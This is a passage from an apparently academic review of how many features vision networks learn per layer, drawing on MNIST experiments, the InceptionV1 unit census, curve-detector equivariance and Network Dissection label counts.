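The number of important patterns also depends on training settings. Penalizing large weights reduced it. Pearce and colleagues say in their main text that adding noise to the training images leaves fewer important patterns, but they report more in the appendix that measures this effect. Without noise, the networks also learned to use stray pixels near the edge of the frame. Counting those patterns would partly measure overfitting, the learning of accidents in the training data.

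The most direct evidence about copies of a pattern at different positions comes from an experiment that shifted the training digits by up to seven pixels in each direction. The layer then learned the same pattern at several locations, and the number of important patterns rose. This is expected of a fully connected network, which has to learn each copy separately. If all copies of a pattern count as one feature, the number of features may hardly have changed.

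The digit prototypes seem to depend on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing, the leading patterns were localised edge detectors, such as those for the gap between trouser legs. The layer and the analysis were the same, so the difference comes from the images. Both datasets are still far simpler than photographs, with small grey images and ten classes.

### Sparse autoencoders on digit classifiers

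Sparse autoencoders also make the activations of digit classifiers sparser, but the dictionary entries aren't always easier to understand. *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, a student project on a website for an MIT deep learning course, used an autoencoder to rewrite the activations of a 64-unit layer in a four-layer MNIST classifier with a dictionary of 256 entries. For one image, 38 of the 64 units had activations above 0.3 in absolute value, compared with 7 of the 256 entries.

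The student then replaced the connections between two layers with connections between their dictionaries. The number of strong connections fell from 2,205 to 458, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94%. The dictionary entries were not much more interpretable than the original units. The 7 refers to a single image, so it is not a feature count for the layer.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, devised a count that reflects how heavily a layer uses each entry. They calculated each entry's share of the total activation and converted the shares into a number of "effective features". Ten entries count as ten if their shares are equal, but as little more than one if a single entry dominates. They applied this count to fully connected and convolutional classifiers trained on two to ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

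Bereska and colleagues' main experiment compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, especially in early layers. In networks with a single hidden layer, adversarial training reduced the count when the layer had 8 to 32 units and increased it when the layer had 128 to 512. Reductions were larger on Fashion-MNIST than on digits. They interpret these results to mean that a network gains features for robustness when the task is easy and the network has spare capacity, and otherwise loses features.

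The loss was greatest in the first layer of fully connected networks and in the second layer of convolutional ones. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. Their counting method complicates the comparison because it treats every position in a convolutional layer as another sample of the same units, so copies of a feature at different positions don't add to the total. In a fully connected layer, a stroke detector that occurs in three places can add three features to the count.

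They advise against taking the absolute numbers literally, because changing the autoencoder changes them all. The comparisons are more reliable, and show that even for digits, the number of features in a layer at a given depth varies with the classes, the width and the kind of training.

### When fully connected networks learn local detectors

The blobs and digit prototypes might suggest that fully connected networks can't learn edges without some special constraint. Pruning experiments show that they can, given suitable images. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 1.3 million photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They removed the smallest 30% of the weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, trained again, and repeated the cycle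 many times. (In small networks trained on MNIST, resetting the weights to their random starting values can be enough.)

Accuracy over 1,000 classes rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time 99% of the weights had been removed. These are poor scores for photographs, but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In the first layer, the units with the most surviving weights had kept connections to small groups of neighbouring pixels. Many of these units detected vertical, horizontal or slanting lines, or patches of contrasting colour. Very similar detectors appeared at several positions, although the architecture did not share weights between them. Second-layer units drew on larger but still fairly compact areas.

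The effect depended on the amount of data. As Pellegrini and Biroli cut the training set towards 2% of its original size, the benefit of pruning disappeared, and the surviving connections came to resemble those left by random pruning. MNIST has slightly less than 5% as many training images as their full set, but digits are much easier to learn, so we can't infer from its size whether pruning a digit network would uncover local detectors.

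Sharp edges in the training images are also necessary. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) made artificial versions of the photographs that kept the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels but removed all more complex relationships, which left the images blurry, without sharp edges. Repeated pruning of networks trained on these images left scattered connections with no obvious structure.

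With the right data, a fully connected network can learn local features without pruning. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated random 28 × 28 images in two classes, one with finer texture than the other. The images had sharp edges, and any pattern was equally likely to occur at any position. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy. About half of its units developed small receptive fields, scattered across the image, and the rest learned wave-like patterns that covered the whole image. A network trained on blurred images with the same pairwise correlations was only slightly less accurate, but none of its units developed a small receptive field.

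MNIST digits have fairly sharp edges, but they are centred, so a given stroke tends to appear in the same region. This may be why plain digit networks can manage with broad patterns, and it is consistent with the extra copies that Pearce and colleagues found after shifting the digits. Ingrosso and Goldt's images had no preferred positions. When they trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of their task, its filters closely resembled the small receptive fields of the fully connected network. The fully connected layer had essentially learned one local feature many times, with a separate unit for each position.

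## Sorting units by what they respond to in a natural-image classifier

Erhan and colleagues' method of synthesising images worked poorly on larger patches of photographs. By 2017 other researchers had improved it enough to make a picture for every unit in nine layers of the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1. In 2020 Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI used such pictures and other evidence to sort all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers by hand. Their totals depend heavily on whether one counts rotated and recoloured copies of the same pattern separately.

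### Growing an image from noise

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a unit, and decide whether to raise its activation at one position or across its whole map. (The second option fills the picture with repeats of the pattern.)
2. Start from random noise.
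3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the activation. Together these numbers form the gradient.
4. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, while discouraging unnatural images.
5. Repeat until the picture settles, then compare it with real images that activate the unit.

With an explicit penalty for unnatural images, each round replaces the image *x* with

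x + η · ∂(a(x) − λR(x))/∂x

where *a* is the unit's activation, *R* is the penalty, λ sets the strength of the penalty and η sets the size of the step.

Without a penalty or similar constraint, the image fills with fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Strides and pooling contribute to this noise by leaving checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses the noise but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step also helps, because only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. These images look realistic, but a viewer may be unable to tell whether a detail comes from the classifier or the generator.

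Photographs alone would be a poor guide to what a unit responds to, because they show whatever tends to accompany a pattern as well as the pattern itself. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one unit in InceptionV1's fifth layer show clocks, but the synthetic images for that unit show curves. This suggests that the unit responds to the clock's round rim rather than to clocks.

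The program generates a batch of synthetic images and penalises similarity between them, which produces a varied set like the one that suggested fur instead of dogs' heads. For one late unit, the set showed several types of ball. The penalty can also introduce unrelated details such as eyes, which is another reason to check the synthetic images against photographs.

### The census of the first five layers

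Olah's team sorted the units into families after considering each unit's synthetic images, the photographs that activated it, its weights from the layer below and its use in the layer above. They studied some units for months and others for only a few minutes.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 pixels | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
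| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 pixels | Complex Gabors, low-frequency patterns, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 pixels | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | up to 59 pixels | Curves, small circles, triangles, frequency changes, black-and-white against colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | up to 91 pixels | Object boundaries, curves, spirals, fur, early heads |

The receptive fields follow from the sizes and strides of the filters and pooling layers. Both "mixed" layers have four parallel branches with different filter sizes, so the table lists the largest receptive field for each layer.

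Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of the filters in conv2d0, or about 54 units, according to *Distill*, a summary of the census in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Gabor filters are the striped edge detectors that were missing from the digit networks. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Many of the layer's filters are messier than those in other photograph classifiers, possibly because the training signal reached the early layers poorly. InceptionV1 predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and a later version that uses one of them has cleaner filters. The share of units that fit a tidy family therefore depends partly on how well training worked.

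In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units, roughly 48, detect lines. Units that respond to textures or colours are also common, and a single unit detects very tiny circles.

The variety of units increases sharply in mixed3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes one of the less expected families, 15 units (6% of the layer) that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other. Another nine units (3.5%) distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones.

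Dynamically Typed reports more than a dozen families of units by mixed3b. Individual families can be small. All the units related to curves, including those for circles, spirals and S-shapes, total 30, or 6% of the layer. The layer contains both early head detectors and simple colour detectors, so it doesn't match a single step of the textbook sequence.

The number of units rises from 64 in conv2d0 to 480 in mixed3b. Two families cover most of conv2d0, while mixed3b has more than a dozen. Unlike the number of units, the variety of families is a finding about the trained network, but it also depends on how finely the researchers divided the units. They called the families ad hoc and asked whether a better taxonomy existed. They suspected that some families were real groupings, but they regarded many others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them.

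The branches provide some evidence that the groupings are not purely subjective. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that all nine black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are in its branch with 5 × 5 filters, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in its 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of 480 units. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be below one in 10⁸ for the black-and-white detectors and below one in 10²⁰ for the curve-related units.

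Training had grouped units that people also group together. Filter size may explain part of this, since larger filters could suit some patterns better. But Voss and colleagues point out that the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors, although the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features.

Many units were hard to describe, especially in mixed3b. Some seemed to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. Around 2020, the researchers estimated that they understood about 80% of the early units and about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 units quite well. A count of unit families in these layers therefore covers only the units that could be described, and the variety among the rest is unknown.

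### From an edge to a circle

With the census, we can also follow one line of features upwards and see what each layer adds. A Gabor filter in conv2d0 responds to an edge only if it has a particular angle and position within the filter, and is dark on a particular side. These filters usually come in pairs, with the weights of one roughly the negative of the other's. For example, one might respond to a horizontal edge with the dark side above, and its partner to one with the dark side below.

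A complex Gabor unit in conv2d1 has positive weights from both Gabor filters in an opposite-polarity pair and from others at similar angles, so it responds to an edge whichever side is dark and tolerates small shifts. The layer's filters are 1 × 1, so each unit combines different detectors at one position and doesn't assemble a larger shape.

The layer conv2d2 combines edge detectors using 3 × 3 filters. A row of edge detectors with the same angle makes a line detector, while a row whose angles gradually change makes a tiny curve detector. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that a later curve detector receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors with the same orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation.

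A circle detector combines curve detectors of every orientation, each on its own side of a central point. Small curves in conv2d2 combine this way into small circles in mixed3a, and larger curves in mixed3b combine into large circles in the next layer, mixed4a. Reversing the arrangement gives detectors for curves that face away from the centre.

The shapes therefore don't appear in a neat sequence of one per layer. Tiny circle detectors already exist in conv2d2, before the larger curve detectors form, and four consecutive layers contain curve detectors of some kind. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. Much of the progress between these layers comes from cleaner, larger versions of existing detectors. Adding up the feature counts of several layers would therefore count "curve" and "circle" more than once.

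The evidence that these units detect curves is unusually thorough. For one mixed3b unit, a researcher labelled more than 800 images without seeing the unit's activations. The images that activated it strongly nearly always contained curves of the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of curves could raise its activation to 24 standard deviations above average, and it responded to curves in a wide range of sizes and colours.

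The unit is well established as a curve detector, but its weak activations are harder to interpret. It is active at about 11% of image positions, usually weakly, and many of those positions have no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noise, and some images labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves.

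### Ten curve detectors or one

The main curve family in mixed3b has ten units, each for a different orientation, so it counts as either ten features or one feature family. Each unit has a copy at each of 28 × 28 positions, for a total of 7,840 copies.

The relationship between the ten is called equivariance: changing the input in a certain way has the same effect as rearranging the activations. In symbols,

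f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where *x* is the image, *f* lists the ten activations at one point and *g* is a rotation about that point. On the left, *g* turns the image. On the right, it moves each activation to another place in the list. With ten evenly spaced detectors, turning the image by 36 degrees would pass each activation to the next unit. Researchers tested this by rotating images that activated one curve detector, and found that its neighbours took over as its own activation faded. The real family isn't perfectly regular. It has gaps at some angles, which units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill.

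The number of units a family needs to detect a shape at every angle depends on the shape's symmetry. A line looks the same after half a turn, and a hatched texture can look the same after a quarter turn. With one detector for every 22.5 degrees, a network would need 16 curve detectors, eight line detectors and four hatch detectors. Counting each unit as a feature would give four times as many curve features as hatch features, while counting each family as a feature would give one of each.

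Colour adds another kind of duplicate. If a layer has colour-contrast detectors for eight hues in eight orientations, it has 32 distinct features rather than 64, because replacing each hue with its opposite has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180 degrees.

Counting copies of a feature, such as rotated or mirrored versions, as one feature can produce an increase with depth that is absent from the count of units. Olah and colleagues found that the vast majority of early features seemed to vary by rotation, hue, scale or some mixture of these. In the middle layers, rotated copies became less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, became more common. If an early layer and a later layer each had 200 units, with the early units in groups of ten and the later ones in pairs, the early layer would have 20 families and the later one would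 have 100.

It is also unclear where grouping should stop. Copies of a feature at different scales usually sit in different layers, so if all circles counted as one feature, that feature would have no obvious layer. Olah and colleagues' looser examples also include dog heads with short and long snouts, and human and dog versions of the same feature. A loose enough definition of "a simple change" could merge most animal detectors.

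The network also can't replace a family with one unit without losing information. A circle detector relies on the curve on its left facing one way and the curve on its right facing the other, and a single unit for "curve at any angle" would not distinguish them. Orientation may no longer matter once a later unit has combined the copies. For example, left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors feed a unit that responds to the head in either pose. The count by unit is closer to what the next layer can use, while the count by family is closer to the number of different patterns a person has to understand.

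To test whether the families depended on the particular network, Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its units to form sets of 16 rotated copies and made the others insensitive to rotation. In mixed3b, the model learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curves, object boundaries, fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out). This successful prediction makes it less likely that the researchers had imagined the families. But the model's accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, so the experiment doesn't show that a good classifier could work with so few independent filters.

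A theorem gives one reason to expect symmetry inside a network as well as in its output. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant and determines the weights in a suitable sense, then some choice of weights gives exactly the same function with every layer equivariant too. Photograph classifiers meet the equivariance condition only approximately. A mirrored photograph of a dog is still typical, but an upside-down one isn't. This may help explain why mirrored pairs persist in later layers while rotated sets fade, though the theorem doesn't address that change.

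### Finding the families automatically

People who sort units by hand may see the groups they expect, so Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built rotation into an automatic method and applied it to mixed3b. The method uses a group crosscoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Gorton made 32 versions of each photograph, using 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and recorded the layer's activations at matching points in all of them. Gorton then trained the crosscoder to predict all 32 sets of activations from those for the unaltered photograph.

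Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, one block per version. Rotating the feature moves the blocks round in a circle. Gorton compared every pair of entries under all 32 rearrangements and kept the best match, so two curve detectors with different orientations were measured as near neighbours.

On a two-dimensional map of these similarities, the entries formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly, though the method has also found curve detectors missing from the hand count. The blocks also reproduced the expected symmetries. A curve detector's blocks matched only after a full turn, and a line detector's matched after half a turn.

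This supports the idea that the families reflect something in the layer, but it doesn't establish how many there are. Gorton judged the clusters by eye, and some blended into one another. "Divots and corners", for example, formed a continuous range from rounded to angular. The method also groups detectors only if they differ by a change the researcher has built in. This version covered rotation and reflection, so red and blue versions of a detector could still count separately.

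### The later layers

No comparable census of the whole network exists. Voss and colleagues had no full taxonomy even for mixed4a, the sixth layer. However, the pictures in the 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* show what kinds of features appear in later layers. Mixed3a and mixed3b contain mostly small textures. Features become markedly more complex in mixed4a, which follows a pooling layer and has detectors for dog eyes, text and bookshelves. Wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes appear in mixed4c, and particular kinds of snout in mixed4d.

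This broadly follows the textbook order, but layers that detect objects still contain simpler features. In mixed4e, some units distinguish animal species, while others respond to the textures of bread, ice cream and cauliflower. The boundary between shapes and objects is also a matter of judgement. One mixed4a unit looks like another curve detector, but the photographs it responds to show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

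Vision transformers, newer networks that divide a picture into patches and exchange information among them, show a similar progression from low-level patterns to high-level meanings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found this change by using sparse autoencoders to analyse about 6,600 features across all layers. They also found specialised features for curves. The number of features they analysed is not an estimate of how many the networks have.

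In InceptionV1, the pictures become harder to read in the later layers. Polysemantic units begin to appear in mixed4d. Some in mixed4e respond to combinations that still make visual sense, such as sombreros and satellite dishes. Most units in mixed5a respond to fairly specific subjects, such as candles and brass instruments, but their pictures are less clear. *Feature Visualization* describes the pictures for mixed5b, the last of these layers, as "mostly nonsensical collages" and finds that the units no longer seem to match meaningful ideas.

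Counting recognisable pictures would therefore give a low total for mixed5b, which comes just before the network chooses among 1,000 classes. The cause of the disorder is now disputed. Superposition would make individual units hard to read even if the layer's features were clear, but Nick Cammarata, who worked on the InceptionV1 census, argued in 2026 that units are mostly understandable after all.

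## Matching units to labelled concepts, layer by layer

Sorting units by hand is slow, and two people may sort the same unit differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates the sorting by comparing each unit's strongest activations with photographs already labelled for objects, textures and colours. The number of different concepts that a layer's units match serves as its feature count. This count tends to rise with depth, but it also depends on the list of concepts, the layer's width and how closely features correspond to single units.

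### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The photographs come from Broden, a collection that merges several datasets and covers 1,197 concepts. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. The leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit in a convolutional layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pass all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
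2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of these positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Score the mask against every concept, using totals over all the images that have labels of the relevant type.
6. Give the unit its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

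The score is called intersection over union:

score = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

A unit that passes the test is a concept detector. For each layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that its detectors match, rather than the detectors themselves.

Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels, so the mask covers about 500. Dogs cover 2,000 pixels, 300 of them inside the mask. The score for "dog" is 300 / (500 + 2,000 − 300), or about 0.14, which passes. Brown covers 20,000 pixels, 450 of them inside the mask, so its score is 450 / (500 + 20,000 − 450), or about 0.02. The unit counts as a dog detector, although 90% of its mask is brown and only 60% is dog.

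No unit could match "brown" in this example, because even a mask that was entirely brown would score only 500 / 20,000 = 0.025, below the 0.04 cut-off. When masks cover 0.5% of the pixels, no unit can match a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper by much of the same team, shows that with larger masks, more units match colours, textures and other general concepts. For example, a unit that responds to horses and another that responds to paintings are both labelled as detectors of "brown". The team chose small masks to pick out specific concepts. Changing the cut-off alters the totals, but the team reports that it doesn't alter the ranking of networks.

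The union in the formula penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. Every dog activates the unit, and everything that activates it is an animal, so a score that checks only one of these conditions could favour "dog" or "animal". Only "pet" gets a perfect intersection over union.

### AlexNet's five convolutional layers

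The most detailed layer-by-layer figures are for a copy of AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough on ImageNet. This copy was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts, instead of objects. Three people described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other people judged whether the description was valid. Units with a valid description count as interpretable. The percentages below are shares of all units in the layer.

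| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer width | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colour | 36 (38%) | 45 (18%) | 44 (11%) | 19 (5%) | 12 (5%) |
| Texture | 19 (20%) | 53 (21%) | 64 (17%) | 72 (19%) | 23 (9%) |
| Material | 0 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 9 (2%) | 8 (3%) |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 (3%) | 17 (4%) | 16 (6%) |
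| Object | 2 (2%) | 22 (9%) | 109 (28%) | 127 (33%) | 114 (45%) |
| Scene | 0 | 4 (2%) | 15 (4%) | 14 (4%) | 21 (8%) |

As a share of each layer, units shift steadily from colours to objects with depth, but the raw counts do not show this. Conv4 has the most object units, though it also has 128 more units in total than conv5. The share of object units rises from 33% in conv4 to 45% in conv5. From conv1 to conv2, the number of colour units rises slightly while their share halves.

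All these figures count units, so ten units that respond to the same thing count ten times. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, two units in conv1 are labelled as object units, although the filters in that layer cover only 11 × 11 pixels, which is too small for most objects.

Raters also accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels for interpretable units in conv1 and 71% in conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. The number of units with an accepted automatic label therefore rises more than sixfold, from about 21 to about 138, while the number with an accepted human label rises less than fourfold, from about 47 to about 177. The automatic method exaggerates the increase with depth because its labels are least accurate for early units.

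The share of units counted as interpretable also depends on the threshold. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which supplied the human descriptions, raters looked at the 60 images that most activated each unit. A unit counted as interpretable if more than 75% of those images fitted its description. About 60% of units in each layer met this threshold, so by this measure the share changed little with depth, although the concepts shifted from simple elements and colours to objects and scenes.

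### Distinct concepts in VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted distinct concepts in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

| | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer width | 512 | 512 |
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |
| All four types | 70 | 93 |

Conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, matches more objects than any other layer. Parts peak two layers earlier, in conv5_1, which fits the textbook order, though the margin is only three. The two layers have the same width, so the rise from 70 to 93 can't result from having more units.

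These totals are not comparable with the 2017 ones, because the masks cover 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. The objects, parts and materials were also marked by a segmentation program instead of by people. The program's average intersection over union for objects is only 23.4%, and most of its 1,452 "parts" are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object.

Several units often match the same concept. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) lists seven Network Dissection bus detectors from conv5_3 of a scene-trained VGG-16 and 25 from one layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) trained on ImageNet. Those 25 detectors count as one distinct concept. If some respond to wheels, others to rows of windows and others to yellow paint, that count is too low, because the layer has several features that share a label.

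What a network has to learn also affects which concepts its units match. Zhou and colleagues found more distinct concepts in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet objects, probably because objects help to identify scenes. When the 2014 team removed as much as possible from pictures of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

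### Widening a layer

To test whether a layer's width limits how many distinct concepts its units match, Zhou and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on scenes. The wider layer matched many more concepts, though accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than in the original network. When they also tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4, those layers matched more concepts too, and accuracy was about half a point higher than in the original. Part of the difference in concept counts between layers of an ordinary AlexNet may therefore come from their different widths.

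Increasing conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not produce significantly more distinct concepts than 768 units did. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate the factors that explain an image, or that only a limited number of separate concepts may help with scene classification.

The experiment can't distinguish between them, and there are other possibilities. The extra units may have learned features that Broden has no label for, or new features that share a label with existing ones. In the first comparison, the researchers also removed AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers when they widened conv5, so width wasn't the only change. Still, the extra concepts made almost no difference to accuracy. Either they weren't needed for the task, or the narrower layer already represented them through combinations of units.

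### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection looks only at single units, so it misses any feature that a layer represents through a combination. Bau, Zhou and colleagues showed how much this matters by rotating the 256 activations of conv5. In symbols, they replaced *f(x)*, the list of activations at a position, with

r = Q·f(x)

where *Q* is a random rotation matrix. Each number in *r* is a mixture of all the original units. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so no information is lost.

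The number of distinct concepts still fell by 80%. In another test, on 365 kinds of scene, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above conv5, with and without a rotation. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

The drop shows that units are special directions in the layer. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotated layer would have matched about as many as the original. The rotation reduces the number of features that are each represented by a single unit, but it doesn't remove any features from the layer, since a direction that represented "bus" before still exists afterwards.

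Ordinary changes to training can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts matched to units in conv5, although accuracy was slightly higher with it (50.5%) than without it (50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that rescaling lets training rotate the layer more freely. If features line up with units better in late layers than in early ones, the number of matched concepts will rise with depth even when the number of features does not. The rotation test covered only conv5, so it can't rule this out.

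### Concepts without labels

Broden has labels for 584 objects but only 11 colours, so an early layer can't match more than 11 distinct colours, however many colour features it has. VGG-16's conv5 layers already match eight. Broden also has no category for edges or curves, which make up much of the early layers in the census of InceptionV1. Even a "curve" label would probably have merged the ten curve detectors in mixed3b into one concept, because Broden ignores distinctions such as left and right.

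A missing label can also make a simple feature look like an object. Human raters described one unit in AlexNet's conv4 as responding to horizontal lines, while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". The method also misses some features in late layers. Zhou and colleagues note that Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and that a detector for the leg of a wooden stool might overlap too little with "chair" to count as a match.

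A longer list of concepts removes some of this bias. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) chose labels from 20,000 common English words. They used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find the word that best fits the images that most activate a unit.

They applied it to four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units. In every layer, they kept only units whose label fitted better than that layer's average, which left around 310 to 330 units. The number of distinct labels rose from under 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. In the first layer of one network, 19 units had the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. This is better evidence for an increase with depth than AlexNet's raw totals, because neither the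 width nor the number of labelled units changes much. (Only one of the four networks had learned from class labels, though the trend was similar in all of them.)

Using English labels may still favour late layers. The remaining labels included 449 words for objects and machines, but only 45 for colours. The 19 "green" units might differ in shade, or in where the green has to be, in ways that have no common word. Researchers could compare such units without naming them. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe each unit by the average CLIP representation of the images that activate it, and use these averages to measure how redundant the units are.

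Dorszewski and colleagues also analysed ResNet-50, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. They labelled 32 of the 64 units in the first layer they tested and 893 of the 2,048 in the last. A cut-off at the layer's average usually keeps about half the units, so the number of labelled units rises mostly because the last layer is wider.

Their most direct evidence about what a task requires comes from retraining three of the transformers to distinguish 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. After retraining, the number of distinct labels in the late layers generally fell. For blood cells, the share of colour and texture labels grew, while labels for objects and activities became less common. A network's late layers seem to keep fewer nameable features when its task covers a narrower range of images.

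Late layers mostly lose their advantage when units are tested without a vocabulary of labelled concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new images would activate it more. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time. In most of the nine networks, a layer's depth did not significantly predict their success. The exceptions were two networks trained on captioned images, in which late units were easier to understand.

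This test measures whether people can grasp a unit's pattern, not how many different patterns a layer has, so it is compatible with a rising number of distinct concepts. It does cast doubt on the idea that early units are less coherent. (The very first convolutional layers weren't included.)

The newest labelling methods can generate their own concepts. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the concepts found this way were missing from standard vocabularies.

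LINE's main tests use only late layers, where concepts are easiest to describe in words. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which gives vision-language models contrasting examples to improve their labels, also takes its ResNet units from the last block. Neither result shows how many concepts the fixed lists miss in early layers, where they could well miss more.

### Are they really object detectors?

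A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a concept covers 500 pixels and a unit's mask also covers 500, they need to share only 39 pixels for the unit to pass. Gale and colleagues argue that units labelled as object detectors are too unreliable for that label.

The clearest example is a unit in the first fully connected layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, so it passes the 75% test from 2014. But the full set contains 1,241 monarch images, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more monarchs, but at the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it show something else.

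Gale and colleagues found similar problems with units that Network Dissection had labelled. Two units in VGG-16 had the layer's highest scores for "bus", 0.15 each. Buses appeared in only 45 of the 100 images that most activated the first unit, and in 53 of the top 100 for the second. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the highest-scoring bus unit had no buses in its top 100 images.

People also struggled to see objects in synthetic images made for AlexNet's units. At least 80% of participants saw an object for only 4.3% of conv5 units. In the earlier table, 45% of conv5 units were object units, but that network was trained on scenes, and the raters looked at patches of real photographs.

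Part of the disagreement comes from how rare each object is. Monarchs made up 0.17% of the images, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce almost six false alarms for every monarch. Buses made up 0.3% of the test images, so 53 buses in the top 100 is about 177 times the number expected by chance. That unit's average activation was also ten times higher for buses than for other images.

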